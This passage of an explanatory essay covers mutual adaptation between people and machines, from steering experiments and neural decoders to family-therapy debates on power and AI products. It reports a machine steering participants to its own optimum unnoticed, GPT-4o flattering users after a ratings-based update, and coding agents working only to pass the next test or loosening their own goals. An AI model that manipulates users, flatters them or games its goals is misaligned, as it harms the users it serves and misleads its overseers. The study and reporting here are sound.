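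The participants' and machines' policies shifted significantly towards this equilibrium over ten rounds, although the shift in their actions was not statistically significant. At the equilibrium, the person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060 and the machine's rises from 0.020 to 0.043. Accurately predicting the person's reactions left the machine worse off, because it chose each new policy as the best reply to the person's latest way of reacting, without accounting for how the person would react to the new policy.

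In the third experiment, the machine took that reaction into account without modeling it. It used one value of L in one trial and a slightly different value in the next, then moved L in the direction that had given it the lower cost. After ten pairs of trials, this had brought the participants close to h = 0, the machine's best point.

The calculation is short. If the machine's rule is m = Lh, the person's cost is lowest at

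h = (22L/75 − 2/15) / (1 − 2L/3 + 7L²/15)

When L is 5/11, the top line is zero, so the participant does best by choosing h = 0. The machine's rule then makes m zero too, which gives the machine's ideal outcome. The participant is still making the bar as short as the machine's rule allows, but the machine has changed which choice achieves that.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
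|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The costs in the table follow from the published functions. The machine gained and the person lost only relative to the outcome at the start of the experiment. The person's cost rose by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096, but was still a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium. The machines' final costs did not differ significantly from zero, but a test with 20 people can miss a small difference. Their final policies differed significantly from both the predicted 5/11 and the copying rule, so the steering was incomplete.

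A participant would have had trouble noticing the change. The screen displayed the square root of the cost, so the bar was only about 10 per cent taller at the end than at the start, and the increase was spread over ten rounds. The screen did not show what the machine was doing or how short the bar could have been under another rule.

The machine succeeded even though it was slower at this level, changing its rule once every 40 seconds while the person could adjust within seconds. Its advantages were that it could change the rule that determined the person's options and that it evaluated each rule by the cost that remained after the person had adapted to it. The person could change only h. The person was also weaker in the sense that matters for ultrastability, because no rise in the person's cost would have made the machine change its rule.

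The participants could have protected themselves by adapting less. If the machine tries L = 0.9 instead of 1, a person who adapts moves from 0.2 to about 0.17. This reduces the machine's cost from 0.020 to 0.014, so the machine moves L further in that direction. If the person stays at 0.2, the machine's cost rises slightly, to 0.0202, so the machine moves back towards L = 1 and the person keeps the Stackelberg outcome. The person gives up very little by staying, because adapting would have reduced their own cost in that trial only from 0.0854 to 0.0850. By making each of these small improvements, the participants enabled the machine to learn which rules would shift their behaviour in its favour.

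To resist in this way, a person would have to know that the machine was learning from them and know roughly which value to hold. Someone who stayed at −0.2 would only have kept the outcome at the Nash equilibrium. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person could in principle reason at the machine's level and the machine could then go a level higher, and so on without end, but they did not see this happen in practice.

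The same method would help a person if the machine's objective reflected that person's interests. Researchers sometimes tune exoskeletons, motorized frames that assist walking, to reduce the energy the wearer uses. A machine that adjusted its policy towards that goal would steer the wearer to their own advantage only as far as energy use reflected their needs, because a frame that saved energy but hurt the wearer's knees would still count as a success.

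### A decoder that learns alongside its user

When people control a device with their muscles, a *decoder*, the algorithm that translates the muscles' electrical activity into movement, changes while they are still learning to use it. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), 14 people used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a target on a screen while the decoder retrained itself on data from their attempts.

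The team modelled the person and the decoder as two players, each trying to reduce a mixture of tracking error and effort. They varied how fast the decoder learned and the strength of its regularization, a penalty in training that typically discourages extreme settings. Both changes affected how well people followed the target and how they used their muscles to do it. In an article about the study, the telecommunications company Orange reports that a decoder that recalibrated too quickly worsened performance and hindered the user's own learning. Amy Orsborn, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington that the design of such systems had previously been "always ad hoc".

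This looks like the opposite of what happened in Chasnov's first experiment, where a faster machine was better for the person. The fastest machine in that experiment constantly changed its action but kept the same rule, so the person could learn by trial what each movement led to. Retraining a decoder changes its rule, so a muscle contraction that moved the cursor two centimetres a moment ago may now move it three, and what the person has just learned is out of date.

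A simplified case shows how two good learners can interfere with each other. Suppose that the cursor's speed is the person's effort multiplied by the decoder's gain, and that the right speed is 1. Effort starts at 0.5 and gain at 1, so the cursor moves at half the right speed. To correct the error, the person doubles the effort and the decoder simultaneously doubles the gain, which raises the speed to 2. Both then halve their settings, the speed returns to 0.5, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Either could have fixed the error alone in one step. If the decoder made only a tenth of its correction (on a scale where doubling and halving are equal steps), the first attempt would overshoot by about 7 per cent and the error would soon disappear.

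*Deep mechanism design* (2025), an article on using machine learning to devise social and economic policies, compares the problem of mutual adaptation to two pedestrians who collide because each steps aside in the same direction. If a planner and the people subject to its policy learn at similar speeds, the policy always suits how people behaved a little earlier. One remedy is to let people adapt quickly to a fixed policy and have the planner revise it slowly, after observing the responses of many groups.

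A pair is steadier when its two members adapt at different speeds, but the machine that steered people to its own optimum also adapted more slowly than they did. It kept each rule fixed while the person adapted, measured the result, and then revised the rule. Slow changes to the rule give the person time to learn the machine and give the machine reliable measurements of the person, but the machine's cost function determines who benefits from what the machine learns.

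### Whether the user learned at all

Madduri's conclusion that the decoder shapes its user depends on measuring how the user changed. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that the experiment's design cannot isolate that change. Madduri's team estimated each user's strategy by dividing the session into short periods and fitting a linear rule in each that related muscle activity to the positions of the target and cursor. They treated differences between the fitted rules as changes in the user. But the decoder also changes from period to period, which alters where the cursor goes and therefore the situations the user faces.

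A user who follows one fixed rule can therefore seem to have changed. Suppose the user pushes with a force equal to the cursor's distance from the target, up to a maximum of 1. Early in the session, the cursor is often 2 units away and the user pushes with a force of 1, so the best-fitting line of force against distance has a slope of 0.5. Once the decoder has improved, the cursor is usually half a unit away and the user pushes with a force of 0.5, so the estimated slope doubles to 1.

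Waggoner's formal proof concerns the reverse case, in which users who behave differently produce the same estimate. A user who alternates between pushing 1.5 times and 0.5 times as hard as the distance requires can produce the same estimate as someone who always pushes in proportion to it, because the differences cancel within each period. The proof is sound, but it needs either a user whose rule varies this way within a period or data too uniform to determine the slope in that period. If a user follows one straight-line rule and makes no random errors, sufficiently varied data would identify the rule correctly however the decoder changed. The objection is strongest when people respond differently to large and small errors, as they may well do when controlling a cursor with their muscles.

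Waggoner calls the study an important contribution and accepts that changing the decoder affected the joint behaviour of user and decoder. He disputes only how much of that effect is due to the user. The distinction matters if the user later has to manage without that decoder. Some of what the user has learned may carry over to another decoder, but an improvement that depends on the particular pairing could disappear when the decoder is replaced.

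Waggoner's main remedy is to add small random changes to the decoder that do not depend on the user's actions. The user's responses to these changes would help separate the user's rule from the situations the decoder creates. Ashby pushed the homeostat's magnets for a similar reason. Waggoner also suggests modelling the user with a hidden internal state that can change only in restricted ways, and running longer experiments that restart the decoder less often. Random changes would make the device slightly worse during the experiment, which is a modest drawback in a laboratory but a larger one for somebody who relies on a prosthetic hand.

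### Bias learned from a fixed system

A machine can change a person without adapting to them. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants to study how errors pass between people and AI systems.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. This small bias appeared mostly in the first quarter of the session, and people largely corrected it afterwards.

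The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements. The network chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new groups, increasing the bias from 3 percentage points to 15. It did so because the training data were noisy. The participants were correct only 63 per cent of the time, and when the faces poorly predict people's answers, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial data. When they trained the network on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time.

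New participants then judged the faces in 300 trials. In each one they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their mind. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent by the last block of trials. The effect was large, with an average shift of 0.84 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The participants had learned the network's bias rather than simply copying its answers, since they gave their first answer on each group before seeing the network's.

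The researchers repeated the procedure with answers from other people. They also used false labels, so that some participants thought the network was a person and others thought people's answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | Source named to participants | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Chose "more sad", first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
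| AI | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change |

When participants disagreed with human answers, they changed their minds nearly three times as often if the same answers were labeled as coming from an AI. The gradual growth of bias depended on both the label and the answers. The network was more biased than people and more consistent, which made its bias easier to learn.

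A second set of experiments showed that people can learn accuracy in the same way. Participants watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and one that overestimated by about 25 points. With the biased algorithm, their average error towards the right rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small effect (d = 0.28). This error averaged 5.0 points among 50 other people who used only that algorithm for longer (d = 0.72). With the accurate algorithm, the average size of participants' errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32), and in a longer test it fell by 3.6 points (d = 0.64).

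The participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. This may be the study's most important finding about what protects the person, because the bias grew without giving the participants any reason to object. By contrast, in the earlier trials without an AI, people who judged the faces alone tended to lose their bias with practice.

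The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When asked for a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man in 32 per cent of trials before seeing the program's images and in 38 per cent after brief exposure to them. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent. The difference between the two groups' changes was moderate (d = 0.46). The researchers measured the effect immediately after exposure, and Glickman and Sharot say that further work must establish how long such effects last.

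In all these experiments, only the person was still adapting. The researchers had trained the network beforehand on an earlier group's answers and had written fixed rules for the dot algorithms. Bias passed from one group of people to a network and from the network to another group, but the second group's answers never went back into the network, so the feedback loop was never closed. Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", and their results make one plausible, but the bias could also level off. The network amplified bias because people's answers were noisy. If people who work with it become more consistent as well as more biased, their answers would contain less of the noise that led to the amplification.

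### Goals that the experimenter assigns

The participants in these experiments worked for only minutes, and those in Chasnov's study were paid a fixed two dollars for 10 to 14 minutes. A taller bar did them no harm. None of the participants' essential variables was at stake, so the experiments could not show whether a person would resist harder, pay closer attention or simply leave once the arrangement began to harm them. Long use might give people time to recognize steering, but it would also give the machine more than ten rounds in which to improve.

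The actions in the cost games were also simple, since each was just one or two numbers, and the machine's cost changed smoothly with every small movement. A machine that tested rules one slight change at a time would have much more difficulty steering a person who could argue, change the task or ask someone else. But more capable systems have more ways to influence people, so these results are not an upper limit on how much a machine can steer people.

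When people are assigned goals, the machine also doesn't have to find out what they want, as it must in ordinary use. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) describes an assistance algorithm that estimates this from behaviour. Ten people followed a target and were instructed to take an active part for 60 seconds and a passive part for another 60. While they were active, the algorithm's estimate of how much they cared about staying on target rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds. When they became passive, it dropped quickly and stayed low. The researchers call the steady states that each person and the algorithm reached "apparent Nash equilibria", because they are equilibria only if the algorithm's model of the person is right.

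In the laboratory, the low estimate was correct because the participants were following an instruction to stop trying. Someone using such a device at home might stop trying because they were tired or in pain, or had given up on it. Their behaviour could produce the same low estimate, and the algorithm would then settle into a steady arrangement with them as if they did not mind missing the target.

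## Clinical observation of families treated as self-regulating systems

The members of a family, unlike the people in those experiments, have their health, income and homes at stake, and some of them cannot easily leave. From the 1950s, a number of American psychotherapists used ideas from cybernetics to describe families as self-regulating systems. In effect, they were applying the idea of equilibrium to people with unequal power. Their evidence was mostly short case reports from treatment, and they argued for decades about what it meant.

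In *primary health care settings*, Falloon, Harpin and Pembleton credit the idea of the family as a self-regulating system to a general physician, Henry Richardson, whose book *Patients Have Families* came out in 1948, the year Ashby finished the homeostat. Richardson likened the way relatives respond to one another's stress to the mechanisms that keep the body's hormones in balance. He reported successfully treating several stubborn illnesses by finding the strain in the family and counselling its members. The psychiatrist Warren Brodey later put the idea in cybernetic terms. His paper *A Cybernetic Approach to Family Therapy*, credited on a website to Sense of Rebellion, treats the family as an organism with a built-in regulatory system and makes that system the target of therapy.

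### Jackson's account of family homeostasis

Don Jackson, a psychiatrist in Palo Alto, California, gave the idea its best-known clinical form. According to a bibliography from the University of Louisiana Monroe, he first presented it in a lecture in January 1954. In the published version, *The question of family homeostasis*, Jackson (1957) argued that a patient's symptoms may help keep a family's relationships steady. A psychiatrist who relieves those symptoms should therefore watch for someone else in the family falling ill, or for the family working against the treatment.

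One of his cases contains both reactions. A young woman in psychotherapy for recurrent depression began to grow more self-assured. Her husband, who had been eager for her to become less of a burden, now kept telephoning the psychiatrist and hinting that she was getting worse. One evening he called in a panic, afraid that she would kill herself, and the next morning he shot himself.

On Jackson's reading, the marriage had been stable while the wife was depressed and the husband looked after her, until therapy disturbed that arrangement from outside. The husband's calls then acted as a correction, whatever he intended, because a psychiatrist who believed them might have treated the wife as sicker than she was and pushed her back towards her old role. The correction failed, the wife kept improving, and the husband broke down.

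Ashby's veto explains part of this. A whole cannot be at equilibrium while any part of it is moving, so the old equilibrium ended when the wife changed. But this doesn't mean anyone had to get worse. A husband whose wife recovers might sleep better. To explain a decline in the husband, Jackson also had to claim that her depression had been keeping something in him within limits, and his only evidence was the order of events.

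That order of events has other possible explanations. The husband may have been depressed for years without anyone examining him, or the same problem may have been affecting both of them. He may also have sincerely believed that his wife was in danger. In another of Jackson's cases, a man urged his wife to get treatment for her lack of sexual response and became impotent when she improved. That sequence is also suggestive, but we cannot tell from one couple what would have happened without the therapy.

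If Jackson described these couples correctly, a household can look settled while one member is in distress, and that member's recovery can unsettle it. Even one such case would refute the assumption, held by some therapists, that one person's improvement must be good for everybody. Such cases don't show how often this happens, because psychiatrists write up striking cases and rarely report a spouse who was merely relieved. Suppose that 2,000 married patients are in therapy for a year, and that 2% of their spouses would have fallen ill that year anyway. Coincidence alone would then produce 40 spouses who fell ill during the treatment, which is more than enough cases for a paper.

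The idea is also hard to refute from cases alone, because a second member's illness can be read as the family keeping its balance, and the absence of one as the family finding a new balance. A fairer test would randomly assign patients to immediate treatment or a waiting list, then compare the health of their spouses. Jackson later treated the link between family life and illness as something to investigate. In a 1965 abstract reprinted in systemagazin's *Family Process 1965*, he reports six years of work on "normal" as well as "disturbed" families. Such a comparison supplies the ordinary families missing from the case reports, but it does not establish the direction of cause, since a seriously ill child will change how any family behaves.

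### What the family theorists took from Ashby

Family homeostasis in Jackson's account is more like a thermostat than like Ashby's homeostat. The family corrects departures from its usual state but doesn't have to search for a new way of living. *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967), which Jackson wrote with Paul Watzlawick and Janet Beavin, introduced Ashby's homeostat into the argument ten years later.

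They introduce the machine early in the book, while discussing redundancy, the patterning that lets an observer guess what will come next in a sequence. They use it mainly as a contrast. Because the homeostat searches at random and has no memory, they argue, any combination of settings is as likely as any other to come next, and an observer cannot predict it from past behaviour. A system that stored its earlier adaptations would repeat some sequences more than others. Human communication does this, so a therapist can look for the recurring patterns in a family without knowing what goes on in anyone's head.

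The point about memory is sound, but Ashby's uniselectors moved through their positions in order, so the next combination depended heavily on the present one.

Watzlawick, Beavin and Jackson apply Ashby's term "step-function" to a change in a family's calibration, or setting. Parents may enforce a setting for years by scolding a daughter each time she comes home after ten, and then change it by agreeing that she can stay out until midnight. The homeostat's units reset themselves, but in a family someone has to be in a position to change the rule. By 1967, two of the field's founders had already quarrelled over whether to call that position power.

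### Bateson and Haley on power

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson led the Palo Alto research group that included Jackson and Jay Haley. In the mid-1950s, according to The New York Review of Books, the group produced the double-bind theory, which traced schizophrenia to contradictory demands that a child can neither satisfy nor escape.

Haley came to see relationships as contests over who sets their terms. In his view, every message also proposes what kind of relationship the two people have, and nobody can opt out, because declining to set the terms is itself a way of setting them. Symptoms can also set the terms, and a therapist who ignored power would miss how they do this. For example, a woman whose anxiety attacks keep her husband at home every evening gets his company without demanding it, and both can blame the anxiety.

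Bateson thought this a basic mistake. *Gregory Bateson, Fourfold Vision and the Myth of Power* (Palmer, 2024) quotes a letter in which Bateson told Haley that power was "a cultural myth" resting on an anti-cybernetic position. He also resented the 1967 book. He wrote to Watzlawick that seeing his ideas in it made him know how Hawaiian priests must feel when carvings of their gods appear in a travel bureau's window.

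Bateson gave his reasons in notes from 1974 for a conference on the New York planner Robert Moses, which Guddemi (1996) reproduces in *Anthropology of Power*. Bateson argued that "power" is a metaphor from physics, and that the physics of forces and energy does not explain living systems, which run on information. Physical power has a single scale, but among people A may prevail over B, and B over C, without A prevailing over C. In a court of law, the judge, the jury, the attorneys, the defendant and the policeman at the door each have a different sort of power. Even a person in a crucial position is only a part of the system and subject to its constraints. Finally, Bateson worried that people who think of power as a kind of horsepower will always want more of it, whereas living things need an optimum of warmth or oxygen and suffer from too much.

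These are good arguments against ranking people on one scale, but much weaker ones against talking about inequality. In his own notes, Bateson listed what the word "power" really denotes: control over bottlenecks of information, rewards and punishments, the definition of a situation, and the flow of goods and services. A husband can have more of each than his wife does, whether or not anyone calls it power. Being constrained doesn't make people equal either, since a jailer also has to follow the prison's timetable but goes home at night.

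The group broke up, and Bateson left for Hawaii to study communication among porpoises. Haley developed what became strategic family therapy and later worked with Salvador Minuchin, the founder of structural family therapy. As Palmer notes, both approaches made the therapist responsible for producing change.

### The feminist critique

A therapist who sets out to restore a family's balance needs some idea of what a balanced family looks like. Hare-Mustin (1978), in *A Feminist Approach to Family Therapy*, argued that therapists took this idea from the families around them, in which the husband earned and the wife cared for everyone, and treated this division of roles as necessary for health. Virginia Goldner made a similar point in 1985. In a passage that the blog post *family therapy* (2012) quotes, she describes the families of the 1950s as "more nuclear, more socially isolated, and more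 gender dichotomized" than any before them. If so, therapists based their standard of a healthy family on an unusual decade.

Hare-Mustin also described what made the partners unequal. People expected a husband to be older, bigger, better educated and of higher social class than his wife. The partner who gives up most for a marriage has to be the most committed to it, and a woman who had left her job, her relatives or her home town had less to go back to. She regarded conflicts over what a family's rules are, and who makes them, as basically conflicts over power. The inequality also extended to therapy. A father who pays for the sessions has some control over them, because women and children know how hard it is to complain about the person who pays.

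One of Hare-Mustin's cases is a small example of equilibrium. An unemployed father and his teenage daughter would wait for the mother to come home from work and cook supper. Everyone knew what to expect, and the father and daughter had no reason within the routine to change it. Hare-Mustin remarks that not all therapists would have questioned the routine.

Here the weaker party adapts faster. Families expected wives to fit in with their husbands' work, and Hare-Mustin cites research by Dohrenwend that found more change and instability in women's lives than in men's. She thought this contributed to women's psychosomatic symptoms and mood disorders. She also cites a finding that married women had more mental illness than men, while single women did not. This finding is evidence about populations, which case reports cannot supply. It fits the idea that many stable marriages depended on the wife's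 distress, but it would also fit a difference in who married.

Minuchin typically allied himself with the father and pressed him to resume control of the family. Hare-Mustin objected that a father usually has standing outside the home, so "restoring" his authority within it takes away some of the little authority the mother has. She preferred a written contract that the family would negotiate with the therapist and could reopen later. Drawing it up would show the family how rules govern them and give the weaker members some say in at least one set of rules. She also questioned mothers' habit of thanking the others for doing chores, because it implies that the chores were the mother's job.

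### The test of violence

Suppose a man hits his wife during an argument. She gives way, and the house is quiet for some weeks. Then she objects to something, and he hits her again. A circular explanation treats each act as both a cause and an effect: his violence makes her give way, her giving way rewards the violence, and her next objection sets it off. According to Palmer's summary, feminist critics such as Goldner replied that denying the reality of power meant denying the suffering of people oppressed by violence. A therapist who used circular explanations might seem to side with the attacker, or might treat the woman as equally responsible for his violence.

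In 1989 the family therapist Paul Dell tried to preserve both positions by assigning them to separate domains. He placed Bateson's denial that one person can control another in the domain of scientific explanation, and a battered woman's statement that her husband has power over her in the domain of experience, where it is true. According to *systemic view of violence*, a 2008 blog post, Dell held that the victims' suffering is real, that systems theory has little to offer on responsibility, and that family members may well find a systemic account of the violence unfair or even inhuman.

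Dell was right that a therapist can accept a circular explanation without holding the two people equally responsible. A loop needs an influence in each direction, but the influences can differ in strength and kind, and so can the ways of ending the loop. If the man stops hitting, the violence is over, whereas if the woman stops objecting, it pauses only for as long as she never objects again.

However, he conceded too much by leaving the inequality to the domain of experience. How long the pattern lasts depends partly on whether the woman has her own money, whether she has anywhere to go, and what her husband would do if she left. An explanation that omits these factors is unfair to her and is also poor systems analysis, because they are the variables that keep the system where it is.

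Other systemic therapists defended the circular view more fully. *An Ecosystemic View of Family Violence*, also from 1989, warns against blaming the victim and equally against simply blaming the "victimizer". It argues that in both cases the therapist splits abuser from abused, and that this habit of separating self from other itself fosters exploitation. Yet a therapist can say who hit whom without denying that the violence had a history. A later essay, *The Systemic View of Violence*, answers the feminists by distinguishing nature, where all causes are circular and nothing is moral or immoral, from the personal point of view that most people use to judge. This distinction resembles Dell's and has the same weakness, since a therapist has to decide what to do about a particular man and woman.

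Palmer rejects Dell's solution for the opposite reason. He argues that dividing the matter into domains is the kind of thinking Bateson opposed. He would instead see violence in the home as part of a larger pattern in which people and nations use force to control others. In his view, the concept of power would become redundant if everyone thought as Bateson did. That may be true, but it offers little to someone living with violence in the meantime. Palmer concedes this when he accepts that a rival position is still reasonable in societies where people do not think this way.

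Flaskas and Humphreys set out that position in *Theorizing about power* (1993). They attribute the field's silence about power to Bateson's influence and turn to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power exists only in particular relationships and always leaves some possibility of resistance. Guddemi later suggested speaking of power as "relational asymmetry", which keeps Bateson's interest in relationships and drops the comparison with horsepower.

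Resistance can be hard for a therapist to see. If a woman describes the violence in a joint session, the man may punish her for it on the way home, so she may reasonably say that things have been calmer lately, and the therapist then records the couple as being at rest.

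## Observations of people using AI systems

An AI company's view of its users is a little like that therapist's view of the couple. The company can see what people type, how they rate the answers and whether they come back, but a user who doesn't complain may still be worse off. Evidence from ordinary use is more realistic than the laboratory games because real jobs, friendships and patients are at stake. Interpreting it requires some idea of which parts of an AI product can change and what makes them change.

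### What can change in an AI product

Within a conversation, a language model chooses each reply on the basis of the text so far, called its *context*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe this with an equation that amounts to

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ; θ)

Here c is the context, a is the model's action (such as writing a reply), o is what the user or a tool returns, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Unlike the context, the weights have no time subscript, because they stay the same during the conversation. A user who asks for shorter answers gets them because the request is now part of the context. In Ashby's terms, the conversation moves along the paths of a single field.

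Some products also store notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones. A stored note resembles a step mechanism in that it stays the same until something replaces it and can affect many replies. But the user or the program saves it because it seems useful, not because anything has crossed a limit.

Retraining changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch. A developer can also release a model, withdraw it, or rewrite the instructions it receives in every conversation.

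| Level | What can prompt a change | What changes | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user's words, results from tools | The context | The user and the program |
| Stored memory | A fact or preference worth keeping | Notes added to later contexts | The user or the program |
| Retraining | Ratings, test results, sample answers | The weights | The developer |
| Developer's decisions | Test results, complaints, costs | The model on offer, or its standing instructions | The developer |

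The homeostat's relay closed whenever its own magnet swung too far, but harm to a user changes an AI product only if the user mentions it, gives a bad rating or complains, or if the developer detects it some other way. Retraining is the closest counterpart to a turn of the uniselector, but the developer decides when to retrain and which results count as bad.

How much a deployed model learns from its users in late 2026 therefore depends on whether "learning" includes changes to its context and stored notes or only changes to its weights. The context, and often the stored notes, can change all the time. Wang and colleagues treat weight changes as periodic retraining, and they list adding new abilities without losing old ones among the priorities for research. This is indirect evidence about commercial products, and a company could retrain more often than its users realize. OpenAI admits that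 it did not proactively announce one GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Agents that cannot revise their goals

Wang and colleagues write mainly about *agents*, programs in which a language model works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They propose a science of these systems, "Agent Cybernetics", and base part of it on ultrastability. In their version, a fast inner loop keeps the agent working towards its current goal, and a slow outer loop revises the goal when the agent keeps failing to stay within the goal's limits.

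Wang and colleagues illustrate the inner loop with an agent that writes software over hundreds of steps. As error messages and half-finished repairs fill its context, the original request makes up less and less of what the model responds to, and the agent may work only to pass the next test. They recommend that the surrounding program restate the original specification every 20 to 50 steps, along with a list of what still fails. If the same failures persist through several checks, the outer loop should reformulate the goal or ask a person. They report that current agents typically have the inner loop, but that the outer one "remains largely unimplemented".

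This judgement comes from a position paper that reports no experiments. The paper is also inconsistent about which gap is the largest, since in one place it names agents' failure to monitor their own reasoning. Still, the missing loop means a person has to notice when an agent has been pursuing the wrong thing and then restate the goal.

The proposed outer loop also differs from Ashby's in that it changes the limits rather than the settings. If a room will not stay at 20 degrees, Ashby's machine would rewire the heating, whereas this agent might decide that 17 degrees is acceptable. Sometimes that is sensible, as when a user asks for a train that doesn't exist. But an agent that can relax its own goal can also settle without meeting the user's need. Wang and colleagues guard against this by having the agent justify a new goal against the original request and, in some cases, get a person's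 confirmation. How well these safeguards work depends on how well the person can judge the justification.

### The GPT-4o update that people liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

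The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores a candid answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.3 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.86 to 0.66. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. With these scores fixed, the flattering answer wins whenever the weight on ratings is above 40 per cent.

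Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, which recalls Ashby's warning that parts that are stable alone may form an unstable whole. The combined model also scored generally well on standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, even though it had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

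OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It says that it watched usage, user feedback and internal signals over the following two days, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives the same order of events. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who spoke up. The tests before release had not stopped the update. Complaints from outside led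 to its withdrawal, though internal monitoring may also have contributed.

Approval had partly served as a proxy for the users' interests. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. A man may give a thumbs-up to warm praise for his poor business plan and lose his savings a year later, when nothing connects the loss to the answer. This is worse than the worked example of h and m, where harm to the person raised the machine's variable but not enough to reach its limit. Here the measure the developer monitors can improve as the user's situation gets worse, so a harmful setting looks successful.

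OpenAI had reason to use ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and it did not rely on them alone. Its first remedy for sycophancy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would pick up the complaint of a disappointed user who came back, but it still measures approval, and people can misjudge how a system affects them. Glickman and Sharot's participants, for example, underestimated the influence of a biased algorithm. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users like the model. This is better because it doesn't depend on users noticing the harm.

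Complaints worked quickly in this case because the flattery was obvious and a great many people encountered it in the same week. People have much less to complain about when they lose a skill gradually.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who had begun using such a program performed colonoscopies without it.

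Four Polish centres introduced the program in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. Afterwards it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre afterwards, to give the doctors time to get used to the program. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

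Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later period.

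But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from a waiting list may differ in ways that age and sex don't capture, and doctors with nearly twice the work may hurry. The time they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking, would help show whether they hurried, but the study had no data on it. Zhou (2025), in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important and thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study didn't account for.

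Part of the fall may also have been a return to normal. The centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. Unusually good three-month periods tend to precede more ordinary ones, with or without a new program.

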